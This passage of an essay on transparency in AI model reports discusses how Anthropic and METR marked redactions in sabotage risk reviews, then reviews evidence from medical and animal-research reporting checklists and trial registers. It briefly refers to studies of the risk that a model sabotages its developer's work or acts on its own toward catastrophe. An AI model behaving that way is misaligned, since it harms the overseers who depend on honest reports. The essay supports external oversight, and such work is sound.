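A few AI reports from 2025 and 2026 mark what is missing. The most detailed example is Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The opening page states that the company removed some text, either because it would increase the risk of misuse or because it was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify disclosure. It also states that METR, an internal review team, and Anthropic's technical employees more broadly had access to all of the removed text.

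Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applies four criteria:

1. What is the general nature and extent of the redactions?
2. Does METR agree with the published reasons for them?
3. Do they strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
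4. Do any of them matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

METR judged the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR accepted both reasons for the redactions and found the balance reasonable. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where text was missing, which gives readers some assurance that the rest of the report is intact.

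Under the fourth criterion, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the hidden text, which METR had relied on and which explained how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Opus 4 and other Claude models. The final report discloses that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. Readers do not get the estimate, but they learn that it exists and that it mattered to METR's assessment, which is about as much as a "withheld" entry can convey.

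On the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a questionnaire on which it had sought assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list is three lines long, which suggests that describing redactions can take little effort.

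Anthropic continued the practice in 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR had read five passages that were missing from the public version of an earlier Anthropic report, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of that report, each with an appendix explaining how they differed.

Other redactions were less informative. The table of contents in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists "7.7 [Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on levels of protection and one on guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The line shows that an appendix is missing but not its subject. It still has some value, because Anthropic could have deleted it and renumbered the next appendix, and nobody outside would have noticed. A template would also show the subject, because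 each row takes its name from the list of risks.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic redacted an entire incident. The Next Web reports that the company had given an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. In its review, the instance rated the incident among the most informative about the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It also argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic printed the review and called its criticisms fair, but kept the incident redacted.

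Companies rarely publish objections to their own redactions, and this objection gives readers a good idea of what to ask for. But a 24-minute review by the company's own product cannot replace a review by an independent body that can insist on disclosure.

These examples come from two organizations, and most involve passages redacted from long arguments. They show that marking redactions is practical, but they are weak evidence that a developer would write "withheld" beside an alarming test result.

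### When the word reveals the result

If developers withhold only alarming results, readers can infer from the word "withheld" that a result was alarming, and attackers may learn which model to target.

The Forum's tiers would tend to produce this pattern. For eight of the 18 kinds of information they cover, including the main findings and which models the developer tested, the right tier may depend on the result. The Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can examine the claim. But when a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish only the overall level of risk. Both practices are sensible, since a dangerous finding is more hazardous to publish than a reassuring one. However, a reader who knows about them can often guess the result from the amount of detail in the report.

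The developer can fix this by deciding, before it runs the test, which kinds of information it will withhold whatever the result, and filing that list with an outside body. Readers then can't infer anything about the result when the developer withholds something on the list. If it withholds anything else, the entry should say that it decided to do so after seeing the result. One of McCaslin and colleagues' samples includes a similar step, in which a fictional developer tells British and American government AI institutes in advance which results would raise a model's risk category.

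However, a rule that hid all results in the domain would also hide the reassuring ones, which outnumber the alarming ones 56 to 14 in the earlier example of 100 models. Developers would get no credit for safe models, and they would have less reason to pay for tests if they could never publish the results. Other researchers would lose most of the evidence on how the risk is changing.

Developers would also be tempted to break such a rule. A developer with an excellent result would want to publish it, and might argue that doing so harms no one. If every developer with a good result did this, only bad results would be withheld, and readers would again take "withheld" to mean danger. The rule works only if it also stops companies from announcing that their models are safe, and few governments or customers would want that.

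It is therefore better to withhold narrow categories of information, fixed in advance, than a whole risk domain. For its biology test, the invented developer could decide beforehand to publish the score, the threshold and one of the 120 questions, and to keep the other 119 secret. The public would then learn whether the model scored 50 or 90 against a threshold of 70, but attackers would get no laboratory instructions. The entry is "result" in both cases, so the word itself doesn't reveal whether the model crossed the threshold.

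Publishing a score of 90 could still attract people who want to misuse the model. The Forum appears to accept some of this risk, since its brief suggests publishing the overall level of risk even after a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 report also publishes ratings for four catastrophic risks, though the highest is "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", so it does not show whether the company would publish a high rating.

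Some findings will not fit any category fixed in advance. The Forum's example is a test that confirms a specific new biological threat. Even a general statement of that finding may be too sensitive to publish. The developer would have to write "withheld" after seeing the result, and readers would rightly suspect bad news. Readers can more easily accept such an entry if independent experts have read the withheld text and the secrecy has a set end, such as when the developer fixes the weakness or after 12 months, the Forum's example.

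## Whether mandatory checklists make reports more complete

A template is useful only if people fill it in seriously. The best evidence on this comes from medical and animal research, where journals have used reporting checklists for decades and researchers have measured how the papers changed. Some checklists changed almost nothing, but reporting improved a great deal after the Nature journals introduced theirs.

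### Journals that endorse CONSORT

Much of the evidence concerns CONSORT, the checklist for reports of randomised trials. A review for Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Hopewell and colleagues say the review found that trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely on 25 of 27 checklist items than trials in other journals.

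Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reported in their review that only five of the 25 differences were statistically significant. The largest was for allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. About 45% of trials in endorsing journals described it adequately, compared with 22% in other journals.

The 27 items are not independent, because the same trials supply the data for many of them. If they were independent and endorsement made no difference, at least 25 would favour endorsing journals only about three times in a million. Even if endorsement had no effect, nearly every item would favour endorsing journals if those journals attracted more careful authors.

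The review cannot establish that endorsement caused the better reporting, because journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT and few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between those that did and those that didn't. Endorsement also varies a great deal. One journal may mention CONSORT in its instructions to authors, while another refuses to review a paper without a completed checklist.

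### A checklist that nobody compared with the paper

A randomised trial avoids the problem of self-selection. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) ran one at PLOS ONE, a large online journal, and reported it in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. They used the ARRIVE guideline for reporting experiments on live animals, which the journal already encouraged authors to follow.

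Between March and June 2015, researchers randomly assigned 1,689 journal manuscripts to two groups. For 845 of them, authors received an email telling them to complete an ARRIVE checklist, with a page number for each item, before their manuscript could go forward. The other 844 went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know that a study was under way. The journal accepted 672 manuscripts, and trained assessors scored these without knowing which group each belonged to.

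No paper in either group complied fully with the guideline. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant sub-items if the journal had asked for a checklist and 36.8% if it had not. Only one of the 38 sub-items improved significantly, the one on how the animals were kept, including temperature, light cycle and food. With the checklist, 74.1% of papers met it, compared with 52.1% without.

Full compliance is a harsh measure for such a long list. A paper with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 38 sub-items would have only a 14% chance of meeting them all. The medians are a fairer measure, but they also show very little effect.

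The journal enforced the checklist less strictly than the email suggested. If authors did not send one, the journal asked again and then let the manuscript proceed without it. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 31 never had one. Leaving these papers out hardly changed the results, so missing forms do not explain the failure.

A more likely explanation is that nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. An author could write "page 7" beside an item that page 7 did not mention, and the paper would still go to review. Hair and colleagues conclude that a "mandatory" checklist has little or no impact without such a comparison. Requiring the checklist also increased the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

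It is unclear why the sub-item on animal care improved when the others did not. Ease of looking up the information after the experiment doesn't seem to explain it, since authors can look up both the room temperature and the type of cage, yet reporting of housing rose only from 0.3% to 2.7%.

"Little or no impact" may slightly understate the checklist's effect. In a further, unplanned analysis, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group stated whether researchers assigned animals to treatments at random, compared with 29.1% in the other group. For sample size calculations, which estimate how many animals an experiment needs, the figures were 7.6% and 3.5%. Hair and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

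### The Nature journals' checklist

In May 2013, the Nature journals began requiring life sciences authors to complete a checklist stating whether they had taken certain precautions against bias and where the manuscript described them. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (NPQIP Collaborative Group, 2019) compared 448 articles from these journals, about half of them from before the change, with 448 articles on similar topics from other publishers. The researchers removed dates and journal names so that assessors would not know which group an article belonged to.

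The main measure covered four items in reports of animal experiments. Authors had to state whether they had assigned animals at random, whether they had used blinding (keeping the experimenters unaware of which animals got which treatment), whether they had calculated a sample size, and whether they had excluded any animals from the analysis. For the first three, they could comply by saying they had not taken the precaution. The table shows the share of papers that complied.

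| Item | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, before | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 10% | 68% | 6% | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 2% | 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 4% | 64% | 1% | 3% |
| Excluded animals | 14% | 31% | 10% | 12% |
| All four | 0% | 16% | 1% | 1% |

The last row shows a rise from none of 203 papers to 31 of 189 (16%). This is far below the study's original target of 80%, but that target was very demanding. If compliance with each item were independent of the others, about 95% of papers would have to comply with each one for 80% to comply with all four.

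The checklist worked less well elsewhere. For experiments on cells and tissues, only 3% of papers in the Nature journals met all four items after the change. Reporting of animals' species could not improve because every paper already included it. Between a fifth and a quarter of animal papers reported full statistical results, both before and after the change.

The study was observational, so something other than the form may have caused part of the improvement. The new policy probably also made editors and peer reviewers pay more attention to these items. The comparison articles came from 198 journals, many of them unlike the Nature journals, so they cannot show what would have happened at a similar journal without the form.

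Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, made a smaller but closer comparison. For each of 2013 and 2015, they examined 20 papers on animal experiments from *Nature* and 20 from *Cell*, an equally prominent journal. *Cell* recommended that authors report much the same information but had no form for it.

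The share of papers that stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random rose from 15% to 85% in *Nature* and fell from 5% to zero in *Cell*. Statements about sample size rose from 5% to 75% in *Nature*, while no *Cell* paper had one in either year. Statements about blinding rose in both journals, from 35% to 100% in *Nature* and from 5% to 30% in *Cell*. Each group had only 20 papers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between recommending and requiring is large enough to take seriously.

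Some reporting improved without a checklist. Across the two journals, more papers stated the sex of the animals in 2015 than in 2013, and Han and colleagues think growing awareness of the issue was the reason. Someone studying only *Nature* might have credited the checklist.

### What authors were willing to admit

The most encouraging result for a domain-by-domain template is that many more authors in the Nature journals disclosed not having taken a precaution after the new policy. Among papers on animal experiments, the number with a statement that no sample size calculation was done rose from three to 90, while the number with a reported calculation rose only from four to 27.

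The results for blinding are similar. Of the 115 papers that complied after the change, 42 reported using blinding, and the other 73 addressed the subject without reporting its use. The NPQIP group considers this an improvement even though the experiments were not much better, because readers can take a known weakness into account.

Han and colleagues found that in 40% to 55% of the compliant papers in their sample, depending on the item, the researchers reported not taking the precaution. They see this as a sign that authors were mostly telling the truth, since an author who wanted to look good could have claimed to use blinding. But neither study could check what had happened in the laboratory, so this is not proof.

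These results support the idea that a direct question can produce an honest "no", but they may make honesty look easier than it would be for an AI developer. Most biologists did not use blinding, and *Nature* still published a paper that admitted this. A developer that writes "not tested" beside biological weapons could lose a customer or draw a regulator's attention, so it has more reason to avoid the admission.

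### Help for writers, reviewers and editors

Other studies have tested changes to one stage of the reporting process. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) tested COBWEB, an online writing tool based on the CONSORT checklist. It breaks each item into short points and gives an example of good reporting. They asked 41 graduate students in public health to write six parts of a trial's methods section, using the tool for three parts chosen at random. The parts written with the tool scored about two points higher on a ten-point scale of completeness.

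This is a large effect for a simple aid, and it shows that writers omit some items because they do not know what those items require. But the students were doing an exercise based on the plans of real trials and had no results to protect, so the experiment cannot show how a tool would affect writers who want to leave something out.

Hopewell and colleagues drew on this work when they revised CONSORT in 2025. They also published an expanded version of the checklist, with bullet points that list the essential parts of each item. A template could do the same for each risk domain, so that a developer filling in the row on manipulation would know which kinds of test count.

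A related tool, COBPeer, helps peer reviewers look for missing information. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) found that early-career reviewers who used it detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the usual review process. The study compared both methods on the same manuscripts instead of randomly assigning manuscripts to one or the other, so it does not show whether authors then fill the gaps that reviewers find.

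In a randomised trial at the journal *BMJ Open*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) had a researcher trained in CONSORT check one group of manuscripts for a short list of core items and send the authors specific requests for whatever was missing. After revision, these manuscripts were more complete than those in the other group. The trial covered only about two dozen manuscripts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

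Reminding peer reviewers about the guidelines takes much less work but seems to achieve little. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two randomised trials in which journals sent some reviewers a reminder of the ten most important items. The articles they reviewed were no more complete when published than those whose reviewers got no reminder. The reviewers may have ignored the email, or mentioned the gaps to authors who did nothing about them.

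### What separates the successes from the failures

The table sets out who, if anyone, was responsible for acting on missing information in five of these studies.

| Study | What authors or reviewers received | Who followed up on gaps | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Checklist with 38 sub-items | Nobody | One sub-item improved |
| NPQIP group | Compulsory checklist with ten items | Editors worked with authors, though how strictly is unclear | Large gains on three of the four core items |
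| Barnes and colleagues | Writing tool with examples | Nobody | About two points higher out of ten |
| Blanco and colleagues | Specific requests from a trained reader | The reader, through the journal | More complete manuscripts |
| Speich and colleagues | Reminder of ten items, for reviewers | Individual reviewers, if they chose to | No clear effect |

The pattern suggests that a checklist makes reports more complete only if someone compares the form with the paper and asks the author to fix what is missing. The writing tool is an exception, but its users had no reason to leave anything out. The studies also differ in journal, checklist length and type of author, so the table does not isolate the effect of checking.

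Completed checklists are unreliable if nobody compares them with the text. The NPQIP group cites a study by Blanco and colleagues in which the submitted CONSORT checklist agreed with the published paper for only one of six trials.

If the rows of a template refer to pages in a longer report, someone has to check those pages. A journal editor can do this before publication and reject the paper. For a model report, a customer, an outside evaluator or a regulator would have to do it.

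The length and wording of the form probably also matter. Hair and colleagues used 108 questions to assess the ARRIVE guideline. On one question, whether a paper specified the unit of analysis, two assessors agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. In the Nature study, assessors agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper stated the species, but only half the time on whether the amount of variation was similar between the groups of animals.

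If trained assessors cannot agree on whether a paper meets an item, an author is unlikely to know how to meet it. Both teams therefore recommend measuring agreement between assessors while developing a checklist, and Hair and colleagues suggest starting with fewer items. The designers of a template could give ten people the same description of a developer's tests and ask them to choose an entry for each risk domain. If half choose "result" for cyberattack and half choose "partly tested", the row needs a better definition.

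The evidence on timing is less clear. PLOS ONE asked for its checklist at submission. The NPQIP group writes that the Nature journals asked for theirs during revision. Han and colleagues, who confirmed the procedure with the editors, write that *Nature* required it before peer review and asked for a new one with each revision. On either account, authors could still change the text but had already finished the experiments.

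A checklist that authors first see after finishing a study can make them disclose that they did not use blinding, but by then it is too late to add it. Han and colleagues point out that *Nature*'s checklist was available online, so researchers could consult it when planning. AI developers should likewise see the template before they begin testing, because if they first read it in the week of release, they can do little about an empty row except write "not tested".

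Checking reports takes work. The NPQIP group needed 17 months to assess 881 articles, even with 35 volunteers, though it checked many more details than a template would contain. The researchers have since checked some items with software that searches for standard phrases, with an accuracy above 80%. Similar software could probably find an empty row in a model report easily, but a person would still have to judge whether the reason given makes sense.

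### Items that ask about omitted outcomes

The admissions in the Nature journals were about methods. A template would also require developers to admit when they are withholding a result. CONSORT Harms, an extension of CONSORT for reporting side effects, has a similar item, under which authors who leave an outcome out of their report should explain why and say where readers can find the data.

In *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty*, Behroozian, Ripan and colleagues (2024) checked 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery for this information and found that none met the checklist item.

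The review covered trials published from 2005 to August 2023, but the version of CONSORT Harms that it used came out only in April 2023. Just three of the 58 trials appeared after that, and their authors had probably finished writing before they could have seen it. The review's result therefore shows how rarely authors explain an omission when nobody has asked them to, but it is almost no evidence of what they would do if a journal required an explanation.

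Another review, *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* (Colcott, Guerin and colleagues, 2024), used the same item and had a similar result. It assessed eight trials that combined the drug MDMA with psychotherapy, and one met the item. Seven of the eight date from 2021 or earlier, so their authors could not have used the new checklist either.

Across the two reviews, one of the 66 trials explained an omitted outcome, and at least 62 were published before the checklist. Both reviews applied the item to every trial, including any that reported all their outcomes and so had nothing to explain. The reviewers would have had to compare each report with the trial's original plan to know how many trials left out an outcome without explaining why.

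CONSORT Harms also asks authors to state when no harm occurred. Of the 58 trials of nose surgery, 11 reported that patients had suffered harm, 21 stated that none had, and 26 neither mentioned harms nor directed readers to another source. A patient who read one of those 26 could not tell whether the operation had been safe or the surgeons had not kept track of harms.

More authors made this statement than explained an omission, perhaps because "no patient was harmed" is good news. But only one of the eight MDMA trials met the item, so authors may leave out even good news when nothing prompts them to report it.

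Just over half of the nose surgery trials appeared in journals that endorsed CONSORT in some form. Those trials met an average of 38% of the relevant items on the harms checklist, compared with 34% for trials in other journals, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the other evidence that endorsement by itself does little to make reports more complete. Trials in the journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal, met 46%.

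Editors can enforce a checklist item about blinding more easily than one about omitted outcomes. Any reader can see that a paper does not mention blinding and ask about it. Readers can notice an omitted outcome only if they already know that the researchers measured it. A fixed list of risk domains would show an editor or regulator which domains a report leaves blank, but not whether the developer has results for them.

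### Stock answers

When a form is compulsory, people may fill it with phrases that satisfy the rule but tell the reader nothing. Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2023) found examples of such phrases in *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*. They examined 500 papers on animal experiments, half from 2009 and half from 2018, each with at least one author at a Danish university, for what they reported about replacing animals, using fewer of them and reducing their suffering.

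Of the 250 papers from 2018, 18 claimed to follow the ARRIVE guidelines, and none came close to full compliance. Only three included a checklist. In these, Kousholt and colleagues found contradictions between the checklist and the paper. Authors had left out information on the animals' health and welfare or marked it "not relevant", although health is relevant to every experiment on living animals. Kousholt and colleagues concluded that the authors had spent very little time on the checklist or knew little about the subject.

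Three checklists are too few to show how common this is, but the example illustrates why anyone who enters "not applicable" should have to name the property of the model that rules out the harm. An author would have found it difficult to complete the sentence "The animals' health is not relevant because..."

The same study shows that a standard sentence is much easier to get than a description. By 2018, 97% of the papers stated that the experiments complied with the law on animal research, up from 88% in 2009. Kousholt and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers comply when journals insist on a statement. Yet only 8% of the 2018 papers described a specific method for reducing the animals' suffering. An AI developer could similarly write "we tested this domain in line with our safety policy" in every row without describing any tests.

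This problem has a longer history in UK company reporting. Under the "comply or explain" rule, listed companies must follow a code of good governance or explain why they have departed from it. For example, a company whose chief executive also chairs the board can keep that arrangement if it gives a reason. Similarly, a developer may enter "not tested" but must explain why it skipped the test.

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. More companies complied with the code over time, but those that didn't often gave standard explanations. They concluded that the comply-or-explain approach worked very well in getting companies to comply and less well in getting them to explain.

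Under the code, shareholders judge whether an explanation is good enough, and a shareholder who is happy with the profits may not care. A company can then write that its arrangements "suit its present circumstances" year after year. The equivalent on a template would be "further testing was not proportionate to the risk". A reader can recognise such an answer because it would fit equally well in another row or on another company's form, and so explains nothing about this model.

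A template can make stock answers harder to write by requiring specific facts along with the reason for not running a test. A developer that cites lack of time might have to state when it started testing and how long the missing test would have taken. One that says it found no credible test might have to name the tests it rejected. These details also make a false answer easier to disprove.

Since 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has asked authors to complete a checklist about their papers, with questions such as whether they describe the limitations of the work and provide the code. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", which are also three of the template's basic answers. The conference rejects papers submitted without the checklist. It also tells authors in its guidance that "no" is acceptable if they justify it, which should make it easier to answer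 honestly.

Evidence on whether mandatory checklists make reports more complete is limited. NeurIPS introduced an earlier version of its checklist in 2019, and Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021) report that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to about three quarters in a year. But the conference introduced a policy encouraging code submission at the same time, so the checklist may have had little to do with the increase.

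Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied 10,405 anonymous responses to a similar checklist at language technology conferences. Authors claimed to release their code in only 46% of submissions, so they were not simply answering "yes" to everything. However, papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Better papers may naturally have more "yes" answers, but an author who notices the pattern has a reason to avoid "no", despite any assurances in the official guidance.

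The answers in that study were self-reported. A reviewer can follow a link to check an author's claim that code was released, but there is no such link for checking a claim that an experiment was never run.

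## Checking the statements against other records

If a developer writes "not tested" beside manipulation, readers can't tell from the entry alone whether it is true. To check it, someone has to compare the entry with another record, such as a test plan filed in advance, a log of who used the model, or another organization's report.

### What would contradict each entry

| Entry | What could show it to be false | Who holds that record | Can an outsider see it? |
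|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A plan that lists further tests or a different threshold; the full set of scores | A register; the developer or evaluator | The plan, if it is public, but seldom the scores |
| Partly tested | Logs showing that the test finished before publication | The developer or evaluator | No |
| Not tested | Logs of the test; another organization's account of it; a plan that lists it | The developer or evaluator; the other organization; a register | Published accounts and public plans, but not logs |
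| Withheld | The full text, if the stated ground does not fit it; a denial from a body that has supposedly seen it | The developer; the named body | No, but anyone can ask the named body |
| Not applicable | A demonstration of the harm | Anyone who can use the model | Yes, once the model is public |

These records differ in their strength as evidence. A test plan shows only what someone intended to do. If the plan lists a manipulation study and the form has "not tested", the developer may have cancelled the study or may have run it and hidden the result. Outsiders can't tell which from the mismatch alone, but they can ask the developer what happened to that study.

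An access log is better evidence, because nobody can test a model without running it. The log shows which account sent requests and when, and the requests usually reveal their purpose. But the developer normally holds the log, and it doesn't cover anyone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer.

SB 53, the Californian law, requires developers to keep unredacted documents, so an investigator could check a "withheld" entry by comparing the stated reason for the redaction with the missing passage. This would not reveal a test that nobody wrote up.

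### COMPare: 67 trials and their planned outcomes

Clinical researchers have long had to list the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure after six months, in a public register before a trial starts. In September 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would consider only trials registered before the first participant enrolled. Hopewell and colleagues credit this policy with a substantial increase in registration.

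In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) used these plans to check every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers. For each of the 67 trials, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began and, if there was none, used the register entry. They then searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome. At least three people checked each trial.

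CONSORT allows authors to change a trial's outcomes if they disclose the change and give a reason, so the team counted any openly declared change as correct reporting.

Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had undeclared discrepancies. The researchers had planned 97 primary outcomes (a trial's main measures) and 818 secondary ones. They left 19 primary and 367 secondary outcomes out of their papers, and added 365 outcomes without disclosing that these were not in the plans.

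| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes reported | Undeclared additions per trial | Trials needing a correction letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
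| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The figures for *Annals* and the *BMJ* come from very few trials, so they are weak evidence about those journals in general. The overall pattern matches earlier research. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 similar studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies examined whether the changes favoured statistically significant outcomes, and found that they did in half of the trials.

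Endorsing CONSORT had not stopped the omissions, but outsiders found them by comparing the papers with a list fixed in advance. They could not have identified the omissions from the papers alone.

A discrepancy does not show that anyone meant to deceive, because some undeclared additions are made at a journal's request. In Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, 94 of 258 trial authors said that editors or reviewers had asked them for extra analyses. Most complied, often to avoid rejection, and 72 of the 94 said that the published article did not mark these analyses as unplanned. Only 29% of the authors invited to the survey responded, so the true share could be quite different.

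### What editors and authors said about the discrepancies

The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. *Annals* and the *BMJ* published theirs online immediately. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction of its outcomes, from the *BMJ*.

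Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* denied ever requiring authors to comply with CONSORT, although the journal was on the list of endorsers. They and the editors of *JAMA* also said they lacked space to print every outcome. Goldacre and colleagues reply that the papers still included an average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes. This reply is weaker for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose papers added 63 outcomes but omitted 214 secondary ones, so removing the additions would not have made enough room. The journal could still have printed a sentence telling readers which outcomes were missing, since that takes very little space.

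The *New England Journal of Medicine* also suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. This took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial, far more than most doctors could spend on one paper.

*Annals* editors reasonably objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor and that register entries are often vague or out of date. But CONSORT already allows researchers to replace a poor outcome if they declare the change, and a vague register entry is better than none. The editors said they relied mainly on protocols, yet none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial. For one of them, *Annals* had published a statement that the protocol was available on request. When the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected the statement.

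A second *COMPare* paper (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) analysed replies from the trials' authors. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters, but only eight clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. One team said it had not fully described two of its three primary outcomes because of the word limit, but its trial paper also reported 16 outcomes that the team had not planned.

Some authors argued that it was enough to fix the outcomes before anyone analysed the data. This gives some protection against picking the best results, but readers still need to know that the plan changed while the trial was under way. Another team complained that COMPare counted the same measurement at different times as separate outcomes. This makes the totals of 386 and 365 larger than some readers would expect. It probably has less effect on the number of trials with a discrepancy, since a trial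 needed only one undeclared change to be counted.

Three teams wrongly said their mistake was failing to update the register to match their paper. Such an update would erase the evidence of the change unless the register kept the old entry. The COMPare team could look up old entries, and a register of AI test plans would also need to keep earlier versions of its entries available.

Goldacre and colleagues were a party to this dispute, so their judgment of the replies is not neutral. But they published their working for every trial, so editors and authors could look for mistakes. They know of two errors among the 756 discrepancies they identified. There may be others, but the main findings could still hold even with many more errors.

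The project also shows that publicizing omissions does not always get them corrected, since most of the papers stayed unchanged after their omissions became public. Goldacre and colleagues had hoped to continue monitoring the journals, but gave up because of the workload and the rejected letters.

### Gaps that nobody can explain

Without a plan, outsiders often cannot tell why a result is missing. In *Reasons for missing evidence in rehabilitation meta-analyses*, Lazzarini, Yousif and colleagues (2023) examined 131 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials. Of the 1,761 trials that could have contributed, 717 were missing from the calculations. The researchers read the trials' reports and any plans they could find, and assigned a reason for each missing trial's absence.

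Two of their categories correspond closely to entries on the template. If neither the plan nor the report mentioned the outcome, they called it "inadequate planning", which resembles "not tested". If the plan included the outcome but the report did not, they called it "selective reporting", which is roughly the same as dropping a result without saying so. If there was no plan and the report did not mention the outcome, they could not tell which explanation applied and put the trial in a separate category.

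| Reason the trial was missing | Registered trials | Trials without a registration |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate planning | 122 | 0 |
| Selective reporting | 16 | 8 |
| Unable to distinguish between the two | 0 | 282 |
| Incomplete reporting | 22 | 38 |
| Justified omission | 40 | 68 |
| Other situations | 10 | 27 |
| Not assessed | 0 | 84 |
| Total | 210 | 507 |

The zero for registered trials in the third row is true by definition, so it doesn't show how registered researchers behave. The 282 beside it is the useful figure, because it means that two thirds of the 423 unregistered trials the researchers could assess had a gap that nobody could explain.

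In the registered trials, 138 outcomes were missing from the report. The researchers had planned 16 of these and had never planned the other 122. If the 282 unexplained gaps had the same mix, about 33 would be dropped outcomes and the rest would never have been planned. The true number of dropped outcomes could be higher, because researchers who do not register their trials may well be less careful or less candid. Either way, a reader could not tell which gaps were dropped outcomes.

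Even "selective reporting" is an inference, because a researcher may plan to measure something and never do it. Distinguishing a measurement that was never made from a hidden result would require a record of the work itself, such as the trial's data or, for an AI test, the access log.

### Compulsory statements that turn out to be false

A required statement can be false. CONSORT asks authors to name their funders, and Hopewell and colleagues describe a review of 200 trials published in 2015 that checked their funding statements. Authors reported only non-profit funding in 54 of the trials, but the reviewers found undisclosed funding from a for-profit organization in 26 of these.

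That means nearly half of these statements were wrong, and the true share could be higher because the reviewers could not count money they did not find. Some authors may have made an honest mistake, for example by not thinking of free drugs from a manufacturer as funding, but readers still could not rely on the statements.

Statements about sharing data have proved even less reliable. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, looked at 3,556 articles from January 2019 in journals that require authors to say whether their data are available. In 1,792 articles, the authors indicated that they were willing to share their data. The researchers wrote to all these authors to ask for it. Only 254 replied, and 122, or 6.8% of those contacted, supplied the data.

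Some of the other statements may have been true when the authors wrote them. According to The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022), some authors cited a job change or mislaid data as the obstacle to sharing, and either could have happened after publication. Others had never had the participants' consent or an ethics committee's approval to share, so they had promised data they could not provide.

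A smaller study, *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, had a similar result. It covered 65 trials published after a new policy on data sharing statements. Only 11 had a statement, and five of those offered data on request. The researchers followed the stated procedure for all five but could not reach any of the teams.

"Data available on request" is easy to write because few people ask for the data. An AI developer could just as easily write that a withheld result is "available to qualified researchers". Someone would have to request such results occasionally to check whether the statement is true.

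These cases show that requiring an answer does not guarantee a true one, even from people with scientific reputations to protect. In each case, researchers learned the truth by checking evidence other than the statement. The cases do not show how often a developer would lie about a test, because they involve promises to share data rather than claims about past work, such as "not tested". The shares also cannot be used in the earlier formula for false entries, which depends on how many developers with bad results lie.

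### Test plans for AI models

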